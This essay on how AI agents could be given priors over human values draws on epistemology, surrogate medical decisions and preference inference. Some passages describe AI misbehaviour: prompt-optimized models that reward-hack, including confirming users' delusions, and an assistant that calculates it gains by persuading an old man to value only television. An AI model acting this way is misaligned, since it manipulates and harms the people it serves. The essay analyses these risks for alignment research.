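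In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) argues for permissivism from cases such as paleontologists who share the same papers but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. A defender of uniqueness can reply that people seldom have quite the same evidence, since they have lived different lives. Schoenfield answers that this counts too much as evidence, since knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio doesn't make someone a better judge of dinosaurs. She also argues that if uniqueness is true, seeing some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black, while seeing one fewer does not. She finds it mysterious what could fix that number. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would determine such numbers, and failed.

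Schoenfield traces rational disagreement to epistemic standards, a person's way of getting from evidence to belief, which for a Bayesian are her priors. According to *Alternatives to Bayesianism* (2024), a person's credences come from her total evidence together with a "hypothetical prior" that represents her standards, so the question of where priors come from is really about where standards come from. The designer's 5% reflects both her evidence and her standards. Giving her the nurse's case notes would change her evidence but not her standards.

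White's best-known objection involves two pills, one that makes you believe a proposition and one that makes you believe its negation. If the evidence permits either belief, he argues, you have no reason to study it rather than take a pill at random. Schoenfield replies that a person who has standards thinks they are more likely than others to lead her to the truth, so taking a pill looks worse to her than studying the evidence. She can't justify this trust without using those same standards, but neither can a believer in uniqueness. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards fails to remove the arbitrariness. In any case, that appeal gives the nurse no reason to accept the designer's figure, since the nurse trusts her own standards in the same way.

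Uniqueness can also allow for much apparent disagreement. According to *New argument for uniqueness about evidential support*, two people who disagree may have different background evidence, one of them may have reasoned badly, or the evidence may support a single imprecise attitude that covers both of their opinions. Permissivism may help less with moral questions than it seems to, since *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* argues that it fails to explain many disputes among philosophers.

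As with Alice's hotel, a range of credences causes trouble only if it includes the probability at which the best decision changes. Rare disasters make this likely. If full care harmed an independent man by 40,000 instead of 40, light help would be better whenever the probability that he is independent was above about 1 in 10,000. Reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred about a probability that small.

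The AI Safety Camp team's *AISC team report* uses a similar ideal, the belief distribution an agent reaches by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, including all its explicit and implicit knowledge. This definition assumes that someone already knows what a well-specified prior is. The team couldn't say what characterizes the ideal distribution or whether a given situation has only one. Their best guess was that a prior has to capture everything the designer knows about where the written goal stops matching the real one, with "don't kill people" as an extreme example. Much of this knowledge is implicit. The designer would recognize a bad outcome if she saw one, but she couldn't list them all in advance.

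### Asking people for the prior

In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to get such knowledge out of people. A neural network trained on examples answers new questions using a hidden prior, which depends on details such as which network the training procedure finds most easily. Christiano thinks these answers are nowhere near what a person would ideally believe after seeing the same examples, and he wants to use the person's prior instead.

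If there are few examples, she can study them and answer the new questions herself. If there are many new questions, she can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate her on the rest. The hard case is when there are too many examples for anyone to read. Christiano then adds a text, Z, containing a few pages of assumptions about how the world works. The person judges how plausible Z is, and how likely each example's answer y is, given its question x, if Z is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, and a search looks for the Z that maximizes

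log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over all the examples. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so the winner is the Z that the person would find most probable if she could take in every example. She only ever has to consider one example at a time. Z can also express uncertainty, for instance that some quantity is equally likely to be anything between 2 and 3. The first term then measures how far Z departs from what she believed at the start.

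Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Imagine a collection of labeled dog photos in which every husky stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit the photos equally well, and a network may learn the one about snow. If a person considers the wolf-like description a thousand times more plausible, it wins by that factor. The procedure then runs as follows:

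1. People compare candidate texts for plausibility and judge labels on the assumption that a text is true. Networks learn to predict these judgments.
2. A search finds the text with the highest total score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge those too, and the networks train again.
4. People use the winning text to label a sample of the new photos, including huskies on grass, and a final network learns from their labels.

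Neither Christiano nor Barnes presented this as a way to write a prior over values, but it could be used that way. The examples would be the old man's choices over two years, and Z would be a description of what he wants. An odd rule about which days his daughter telephoned might fit his choices at least as well as "He likes to do things for himself", but a person would reject the odd rule.

The person is still giving her actual judgments, and giving them quickly. Christiano suggests treating her as a source of reasonable priors for now and relaxing that assumption later. To go further, he would use amplification, in which models help a person answer a hard question by handling parts of it, or debate, in which two models argue and a person judges. Z could then be as long as a library, and the models would cite short passages from it. That turns "ideal conditions" into a procedure someone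 could run. But the procedure gives her ideal credences only if she would reach the same verdicts after reading the library, and nobody has shown that she would.

In the comments, Christiano acknowledged another gap. A network trained on N answers and then used for 10N more could give a disastrous answer one time in 10N. It would probably give none during training and about one in use. Matching people's judgments on a random sample limits only the average error, but the danger with a capable agent comes mostly from rare cases.

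It is also unclear what Z should look like. Christiano later wrote that to compete with an ordinary network, Z might have to look much like the network's weights, and that this may only restate the original problem. Barnes considers making Z a network with written notes on what each part does, and having people judge whether the notes fit the structure. She calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written later to clarify an essay by Geoffrey Irving, treats the scheme as an instructive exercise, not a plan.

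Researchers have since built something that resembles the search for Z. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, kept a language model's weights fixed and had another model rewrite its instructions to earn more reward. In three settings with deliberately flawed rewards, instructions that produced frequent cheating usually described the cheating explicitly. In one, the instructions told the model to confirm trusting users' delusions and correct skeptical users, and the model learned to do so. Deleting such passages reduced the cheating. In two of the three settings, however, no instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training. People can read and edit what the system learned, but the search doesn't use anyone's judgment of plausibility. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) comes closer to using a prior. It favors instructions that are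 natural, as measured by a language model, which yields better guarantees for small datasets. Natural wording is easier to measure than plausibility, but a naturally worded claim about what people want can still be false.

A designer might hope that a language model has already absorbed people's priors. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a way to test this. The researchers start with a guess, such as that a man will live to 150, pick a random age below it, and ask GPT-4 how long a man of that age will live. They then pick a random age below the answer and repeat. After enough rounds the starting guess no longer matters, and the answers reflect the model's prior, which the researchers compare with human priors for quantities such as lifespans and baking times. A match would show that the model shares people's actual expectations,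 but not necessarily those they would have under ideal conditions. Baking times also have right answers, which human values may not.

### What would count as evidence

Anyone judging a value hypothesis needs to know what counts as evidence for or against it. For the old man's tastes, the evidence is what he says, does and regrets. For moral hypotheses, it is harder to say what the evidence is. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats credences in moral theories as something people can improve by learning more, and considers how much that learning is worth. The usual candidates for moral evidence are intuitions, but Williamson complains that philosophers who cite them often don't say whether the evidence is what is intuited or the fact that someone intuits it. If the designer knows that cruelty is wrong, every hypothesis that approves of cruelty gets probability 0. If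 she knows only that cruelty seems wrong, such a hypothesis loses probability only to the extent that cruelty would be unlikely to seem wrong if the hypothesis were true.

Dale and Saad examine arguments that our intuitions are poor evidence because natural selection shaped them. They compare learning this to discovering that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Suppose a moral claim has a prior probability of 50%. If people would have the intuition 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it isn't, having the intuition raises that probability to 75%. If evolution would have produced the intuition 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the probability stays at 50%.

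The evolutionary origin of an intuition matters if the prior is about what is good independently of anyone's attitudes. If the prior is about what people actually value, the intuition is as good evidence as before, because evolution gave them the values they have. The origin also matters if the prior is about what people would value with full information, since some might change their minds on learning where their intuitions came from. Dale and Saad stress that arguments against intuitions based on their evolutionary origin are very controversial, but they note that an argument can affect how confident someone should be without being sound. If an engineer's evidence misleadingly suggests that all her values are mistaken, it seems wrong for her to build them into an AI.

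### Using a standard that nobody can meet

Nobody can calculate ideal credences. Williamson adds that people often can't tell what their evidence is. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra thinks he knows that he saw a zebra, so he wrongly counts this as evidence. Williamson argues that other theories of evidence have the same problem, because people can be just as wrong about their own minds.

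The designer can still use the ideal as a guide, because she only has to recognize improvements. She can remove a contradiction, include the refused room, or ask the nurse. She can also estimate whether an improvement is worth the trouble. Suppose she thinks a week of interviews would move her credence to either 5% or 13%, with equal chances. Her credence now should be the average, 9%, so without the interviews she would choose light help, worth 6. If she does the interviews first, she will choose full care at 5%, worth 7.5, and light help at 13%, worth 6. That averages 6.75, so the interviews are worth doing if the effort they take is worth less than 0.75.

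This works less well when idealizations disagree. More coherence and more evidence both raised her figure from 5%, so she could safely move up. But she can't settle whether to count the month with a carer by gathering more evidence. That depends on which changes she regards as improvements, which is a value judgment, and people who reflect separately may reach different conclusions. Dale and Saad find a similar problem with rejecting all human values and having AI follow the true moral theory instead, because choosing that criterion also takes a value judgment. They suggest that the right target may depend on what the system can affect. A personal assistant can perhaps follow its user's preferences, so the designer might ask the old man whether he would want a trial month to count, but humanity as a whole wouldn't give one answer to that question.

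Even perfect use of the evidence doesn't guarantee the promised value. Williamson points out that true evidence can mislead, as when someone skillfully frames an innocent woman and the fingerprints and witnesses make her guilt very probable. Suppose the only nurses the designer can reach work where nearly every patient has already chosen full care, and she has no way to learn this. Her evidence may then support 5%, and she would be right to enter it. If 12% of such men value independence most, the assistant will still deliver less than the promised value, on average.

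## Correct as matching a fact about people

Suppose a designer reasons well from misleading evidence and assigns a 5% prior probability to her client valuing independence most, when 12% of men like him do. Anyone who calls her prior wrong for that reason is comparing it with a fact about people. There are at least three such facts, and a prior can match one without matching the others. They are how often each set of values occurs in a population, the starting point from which people acquire values and recognize them in others (which some researchers call the human prior), and what the client, or humanity as a whole, really values.

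### Counting people

The guarantee applies most directly when the distribution P in the derivation gives the frequencies of values in a real population. Suppose the care assistant serves thousands of men, and 12% of them value independence most. If its prior is 12%, its two utility functions are right, and it interprets the evidence correctly, then the average result over those men will equal the average promise.

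Medical researchers have tried to measure frequencies like this. Doctors often treat patients who can't speak for themselves and left no instructions. Most American states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices. Researchers asked people which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asked their surrogates to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than those the law would assign.

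According to that review, talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. Other evidence is more mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which compares studies of surrogates' predictions, gives a median agreement of 71% and lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried predicting without any knowledge of the individual. Using published polls, they wrote a rule that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both did better than 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

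A high score can come entirely from agreement among patients. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke, and 195 of them wanted a clot-dissolving drug. Their surrogates guessed correctly 96% of the time, but someone who guessed "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18 across the study's four scenarios.

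A frequency can be exactly right and still not determine what to do. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If a hospital's prior is 75% and it always follows the majority, it acts against the wishes of one patient in four. Whether it should follow the majority also depends on how bad each mistake is, which the hospital has to judge because counting patients gives it only the probabilities. If letting someone die against their wishes is more than three times as bad as keeping someone alive against their wishes, the hospital should continue treatment.

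### From the population to the patient

Many critics object to treating patients as statistics. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that a medical decision should follow the patient's own values, not broad correlations with race, age or social status. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) discusses the strictest version of this view, which allows the decision to draw only on reasons and evidence that the patient would have used.

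In response, Earp and colleagues propose a personalized predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar material. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would accept it. The model would also predict how sure she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

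A Bayesian can use both methods, treating the share of similar women who would refuse as a prior and S's emails as evidence that updates it. On this view, the critics have a good argument against stopping at the prior when more evidence is available. The ethical part of their objection remains, since someone may think a correlation is the wrong kind of reason even when it predicts well.

In tests so far, machines have predicted patients' choices about as well as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of aging to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic data, one on the sort of data that health records contain, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three beat the participants' partners, and the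 best accuracy was 70.6%. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, reports 70.5% for GPT-4, which inferred patients' preferences from a sample of their earlier choices. In one of Cheng's experiments, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then leveled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, caution that such figures come from groups with similar preferences, so it is unclear how well the method works for people who differ from the average.

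Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own. They also admit that nobody can fully check any method of this kind, because a patient who dies can't confirm the decision and one who recovers may have changed in the meantime. The studies therefore measure what competent people say they would choose in imagined situations, which may differ from what they would want in real ones.

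### A prior that matches by construction

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their Minecraft experiments because they controlled where the goals came from. Earlier researchers had asked participants to build any house they liked and had recorded the results. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 blocks, set some houses aside for testing, and drew the training goals from the rest. The assistant's network learns to predict, from what the player has done so far, which type of block belongs at each location. It never lists the possible houses with a probability for each.

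With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the player took 179 actions instead of 245. Sixteen people then built houses with several kinds of help and rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

The researchers assigned each player a house from the test set, so the players' goals came from the same collection as the training goals. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what an assistant can do when its prior matches the frequencies of players' goals. It is weaker evidence about how the assistant would do with a player who wants to build something else, such as a bridge.

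### Which people to count

The old man belongs to many groups, and the share who value independence most differs between them. Suppose it is 12% among men of similar age and circumstances, 6% among men from his home town, and 20% among his fellow retired sailors. Light help is the better choice when the share is above 8%, so full care is better if we use the home-town figure, and light help is better if we use either of the others. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which John Venn described in the 1860s.

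Narrowing the group doesn't solve the problem. There may be only four retired sailors of his age in his home town, and perhaps nobody has asked any of them. The narrowest group contains only the man himself, and there the share is either 0% or 100%. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that all probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Shalowitz and colleagues propose something similar for medicine, in which a computer would consider every characteristic that the data link to treatment preferences. This advice is sensible, but it makes the correct prior depend on which surveys have been done.

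A prior over the values of humanity as a whole has no observed frequency to match, because humanity is a single case and nobody has observed other civilizations. Human cultures can't serve as the sample, because they share ancestors, influence one another, and are parts of humanity rather than separate instances of it. Someone could imagine rerunning history many times and counting the outcomes, but would first have to decide which histories were likely, and that takes another prior.

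Frequencies are also unavailable when the outcome is new, even for a single person. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx notes that a music service can predict which unfamiliar bands a listener will like because other people have already heard them. No such data exist for new technologies or new kinds of catastrophe, and more capable systems will face such outcomes more often.

### The prior that people start from

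People often judge correctly what others want, even in situations they have never seen. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. In Bayesian theory of mind, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed, an observer uses a prior over beliefs and desires to infer which of them would explain the action. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies will conclude that he made a mistake.

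De Font-Reaulx argues that the same reasoning can lead from one value to another, because people want many things only for what they bring about. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccination helps, she will value the vaccination. Leaving aside any value it has in itself, it is worth the difference it makes:

V(vaccinated) = E[V | vaccinated] − E[V | not vaccinated],

where both averages use her beliefs about her risk of flu. If flu is worth −100 to her and she thinks the vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, then it is worth −4 − (−10) = 6. If she believes she is immune, it is worth nothing.

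This matters for choosing between value hypotheses, because a utility function represents how much someone values an outcome but not why. Suppose the assistant could arrange a robot carer, which no one in the old man's position has ever had. He might welcome it if he refuses visitors because strangers embarrass him, but he won't if he refuses them because he likes doing things for himself. Two utility functions can therefore fit everything he has done equally well and still assign different values to the robot. An observer who understands his reasons can work out how his values apply to the new case, but only with a prior over what he wants for its own sake and what he believes.

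The prior that people use for this is a fact about human minds, and psychologists can study it. A system that matched it would interpret people as they interpret each other. This would probably prevent many bizarre misreadings, but the system still wouldn't satisfy the guarantee. If people tend to assume that 5% of old men value independence most and the real share is 12%, an assistant that copies their assumption will misjudge old men as often as they do. The surrogates in the medical studies had the human prior and had known the patients for years, and they were still wrong about a third of the time.

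"The human prior" can also mean the dispositions from which a child acquires her own values. Two children with the same dispositions can grow up to want different things, so the dispositions imply a distribution of adult values only when combined with a distribution of upbringings. Matching the dispositions would at best be an indirect way to estimate how common different values are in the population. A machine that went through the same process as a child would end up with its own values, which is different from having well-founded beliefs about someone else's.

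### One right answer

If a tossed coin has landed heads under a cup, the distribution that matches this fact gives heads 100%, even though the chance of heads before the toss was 50%. Likewise, if the old man values independence most, the matching distribution is a point mass, which gives that hypothesis a probability of 1. The priors of 5%, 9% and 12% are then all incorrect, as 99% would be.

On this reading, a designer can't be honestly uncertain and have a correct prior. A careless designer who typed 100% for "independence" without ever meeting the man would have the correct one by luck. Giving partial credit for the probability placed on the truth doesn't help. Suppose the designer's real credence in "independence" is 12%. If she enters 12%, she expects her prior to give the truth a probability of 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79. If she enters 0%, she expects 0.88, so this scoring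 method rewards her for claiming a certainty she doesn't have. (Other scoring methods avoid this, but they judge the prior by its performance.)

The fact about the one man is more useful as something for the posterior to approach. For that, someone has to say which fact it is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom did this with a value criterion, a condition that the right utility function has to meet. His simplest example is an agent that must promote the values described in a sealed envelope. The agent doesn't know what the text says, but there is a definite text, so its uncertainty about its goal is ordinary uncertainty about the world. Write C(U) for the claim that utility function U meets the criterion, w for a possible world, and E for the agent's evidence. The agent then picks the action a with the highest value of

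Σ_w P(w | E, a) × Σ_U P(C(U) | w) × U(w).

The first factor is the probability of each world given the action. The agent then weights every utility function by the probability that the function meets the criterion in that world. Such an agent has a reason to learn about its criterion and nothing to gain from changing the text, because the criterion refers to what the text originally said.

The formula works for any criterion, so the designer still has to choose one. The criterion could be what the old man wants now or what he would want after a month with a good carer, since both are definite enough to investigate. Bostrom discusses several possible criteria for humanity as a whole, including what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and what is morally right. Each would lead to a different prior.

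The criterion also has to pick out exactly one utility function. If it requires only that U rank outcomes as the man would, then U and 2U both meet it, and the problem of weight and scale returns. If no utility function meets it in some world, the agent has no goal there, and people dispute whether humanity has a true utility function. The formula also doesn't specify where the probabilities of the worlds should come from. Turning a question about values into a question about facts lets evidence bear on it, but the agent still needs a prior over those facts.

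### The same behavior, opposite wishes

A common reply is that the starting probabilities hardly matter, because enough evidence will correct them. Leonard Savage proved a version of this in 1954. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses, the true one starts with a probability above 0, the observations are independent given the hypothesis, and each hypothesis predicts a different pattern of observations. Then the probability of the true one almost certainly approaches 1 as observations accumulate.

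Suppose the old man would refuse an offer of help 80% of the time if he valued independence most, and 40% of the time if he valued comfort most. Each refusal then doubles the odds that he values independence most, and each acceptance divides them by three. After 16 refusals in 20 offers, a prior of 5% has risen to 98% and a prior of 12% to 99%, so the designer and the nurse now nearly agree.

This works because the hypotheses predict different behavior. When two hypotheses predict the same observations, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them stays what it was in the prior. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people who agree on which sequences of observations are possible will come to make nearly the same predictions. But their theorem covers only predictions of observations, and two people can predict a man's behavior perfectly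 while disagreeing about what he wants.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that this is the normal situation when an observer doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe a person with a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behavior p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help.

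For any reward function whatever, some planner produces the observed behavior. The old man's refusals fit at least these descriptions:

- He values independence and pursues it fairly well, with some ordinary mistakes.
- He values being looked after and reliably does the opposite of what would get it.
- He has no preferences, and simply refuses when someone offers help.
- He wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.

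The second description works because reversing the reward function and reversing the planner cancel out, like two minus signs. Asking him doesn't help, since his answer is another piece of behavior, and a man who always defeats his own purposes would also say the opposite of what he wants. If the observer can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

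Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Since applying the planner to the reward function gives the behavior, no description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behavior itself. The last two descriptions add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest available. "No preferences" needs a planner that ignores its input, and "wants exactly what he does" needs a reward of 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for everything else. The second description is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two minus signs.

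The sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann use the example of anchoring, where irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay. A full account would have to explain why the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, and a programming language designed to do so could make the sensible description short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

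Some of these descriptions do more harm than others to an agent that averages over them. If R has probability w and −R has the rest, the mixture is (2w − 1) × R. When w is 50%, every action is worth 0, but at 51% the agent ranks actions exactly as it would if it were certain of R. So the designer can deal with the reversed description just by assuming that people are more likely to pursue what they want than its opposite. The description with no preferences adds 0 to the value of every action, so it doesn't change the ranking. The description in which the man wants exactly what he does is harder to deal with, because it makes him perfectly rational. If the old man forgets his pills, an assistant that believes this description will conclude that he wanted to forget them.

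Suppose the assistant could also persuade the old man to want nothing except television. Afterwards, his behavior would fit equally well the hypothesis that persuasion had overridden his real values and the hypothesis that his new wishes are what he values, so nothing he did later would show the assistant which is true. Say the assistant gives the second hypothesis only 5%, and endless television is worth 150 under it but 2 under the first. Persuading him then has an expected value of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 150 = 9.4, which beats the 6 for light help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this kind of override and expect it from an agent that gives even a little probability to a hypothesis like the second.

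### Assumptions that behavior can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions they didn't get from observing behavior, which they call normative assumptions. A designer has to build in some assumptions of this kind. The usual one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors. It rules out the reversed description, in which people consistently choose what they least want, but it treats every repeated mistake as a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues modeled specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred a person's preferences and biases together, but their method only covers the biases they modeled.

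Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the biases from data, using simulated people whose biases the researchers knew. A neural network learned how each simulated person planned, starting either from tasks with a known reward or from the assumption that the person was close to rational. Using the learned planner recovered the reward more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planning method with one that a network could learn reduced accuracy by more than learning the biases improved it.

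Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with real people. They recorded five players in 18 building sessions and compared several ways of predicting a player's next action. Models that assumed near-optimal play predicted poorly and built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, when real players had finished 25%. Models that learned from the recordings predicted players far better. Models that combined learning with planning were almost as accurate and also matched the players' speed. Assistants trained with these combined models did best overall, and those trained with the near-optimal models did worst.

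The researchers could learn what mistakes look like because they had told each player which house to build and could check each block against the blueprint. They still had to assume that players were trying to build the assigned house, but that seems safe in a short experiment. Nobody has a blueprint of the values a person lives by. A designer might assume that biases learned in small tasks carry over to large decisions, but that is hard to test in the cases that matter most.

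Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking inside the decision process. They imagine a woman with a strong poker hand who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may think his hand is even stronger and want to flatter him by letting him win. The call fits both motives. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning and calls when it is above half, she wants the money. If it calls when the chance is below half, she wants to flatter Bob. Examining the procedure gives evidence that a single choice can't, and in her case watching her at other tables would help too. But someone first has to establish which part of the procedure represents her chance of winning, and that is difficult in a human brain.

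If everyone shared the same normative assumptions, the designer could try to match the human prior by copying them. People agree about clear cases, such as the forgotten pills, but less about others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Whether the old man's refusals were mistakes may therefore depend on whom the designer asks and which arguments those people have just heard.

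## Weights as choices when there is no single true utility function

Each reading of "correct" so far gives the prior something to be wrong about, whether the designer's beliefs, what the evidence supports, or a fact about people. The third reading assumes that a claim such as "he values independence most" is either true or false, but for some people and some questions it may be neither. The designer would still have to give the agent weights, but no fact about the person would make those weights correct or incorrect.

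### When every fact is in

Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann showed how little behavior reveals about preferences, distinguished uncertainty from fuzziness in 2019. Uncertainty is ignorance about the world, and more knowledge resolves it. Fuzziness comes from having to place an ambiguous case in one category or another, and it remains even with complete knowledge.

Armstrong's example is a person who has never thought about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares futures containing different numbers of people. In 100 imagined simulations, someone introduces her to the subject, with reasonable variations in the presentation, and then asks for her opinion. She endorses total utilitarianism, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, in 45 simulations. She endorses average utilitarianism, which ranks them by wellbeing per person, in 15, and a compromise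 in 40. Armstrong stipulates that there is nothing more to learn about her potential opinions.

The correct probability for a bet on how a randomly chosen simulation ends is 45%. That isn't the probability that she is "really" a total utilitarian, because no simulation represents her real opinion better than the others. A coin under a cup is different, because lifting the cup would show which side is up.

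The designer still needs a goal for the agent. Suppose the agent can bring about one of three futures, and the compromise theory values each future at its average wellbeing times the square root of its population in billions.

| Future | People | Average wellbeing | Total (billions) | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 25 billion | 4 | 100 | 20 |
| Medium | 9 billion | 7 | 63 | 21 |
| Small | 1 billion | 10 | 10 | 10 |

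To combine the theories, she first rescales each so that its best future in this example scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Armstrong lists several ways to combine the scores and considers all of them valid. She could round the person's view to total utilitarianism, average the scores with weights of 45, 15 and 40, or give the theories equal weight. She could also use a smooth minimum, which gives the most weight to whichever theory scores lowest. The last row below uses the plain minimum, which is simpler.

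| Rule | Large | Medium | Small | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism only | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | Large |
| Weights of 45, 15 and 40 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.15 | Large |
| Equal weights | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.33 | Medium |
| Lowest score under any theory | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Medium |

No further fact about the person favors one row over another. Even the counts depend on which presentations we decide are reasonable. If more of the simulations had opened with a description of billions of lives barely worth living, fewer than 45 would probably have ended in total utilitarianism.

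The guarantee doesn't help either, because it compares the value the agent promises with the average of a true utility function, and here no such function exists. If the designer declares the 45-15-40 mixture to be the goal, the large future has the promised value of 0.81 by definition, as long as the agent has predicted that future accurately. With any other weights, the promised value would be just as accurate.

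Fuzziness also changes how the agent treats people. In the off-switch game, Rob gained by asking Alice about the hotel because she knew what it was worth to her. If the spread in his value hypotheses represents fuzziness and the weights are fixed, he learns nothing about his goal from her answer and has no reason to ask. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory, objected that such an agent might obstruct people who later make up their minds, and might use vast resources on values they turned out not to have. Armstrong replied that the loss may be worth accepting to avoid an agent that maximizes one wrong goal, particularly if extra resources matter less to people the more they have.

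### Weights as how much one cares

Dai had made a related suggestion about probabilities in general. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers how to interpret the weights that a reasoner gives to possible worlds before observing anything. They could be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds the reasoner is in, or degrees of reality. Dai finds the weights arbitrary on all three readings, since total ignorance gives no grounds for any particular weights. He leans toward a fourth reading, that the weights express how much one cares about each world, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

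The weights on value hypotheses can be read the same way, and more naturally, since only the product of weight and scale affects the agent's choices. A weight of 45% on total utilitarianism would then mean that it counts for 45% of the final score. Dai's weights differ in that they also determine what a reasoner expects to observe, whereas Armstrong's weights apply after all the observations have been made.

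A commenter on Dai's post objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well put them all on worlds where everything goes our way. Dai answered that people don't care only about those worlds. He asked whether the commenter would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. They probably wouldn't, which suggests that their weights already favor worlds without miraculous luck.

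This seems a good answer for someone setting her own weights, because what she already cares about limits which weights she can sincerely choose. It is much weaker when a designer sets weights for somebody else. A care company could put most of the weight on the hypothesis that its clients are content with the cheapest service, and nothing the company itself cares about would prevent this.

### Preferences made up on the spot

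Experiments on gambling and shopping suggest that the problem in Armstrong's example is not limited to population ethics, where few people have settled views.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between bets in pairs and later to price each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a high probability of winning, such as a 99% chance of $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a bigger prize, such as a one-in-three chance of $16 and otherwise a loss of $2. These two bets are worth almost the same on average. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants gave the big-prize bet the higher price every time they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward.

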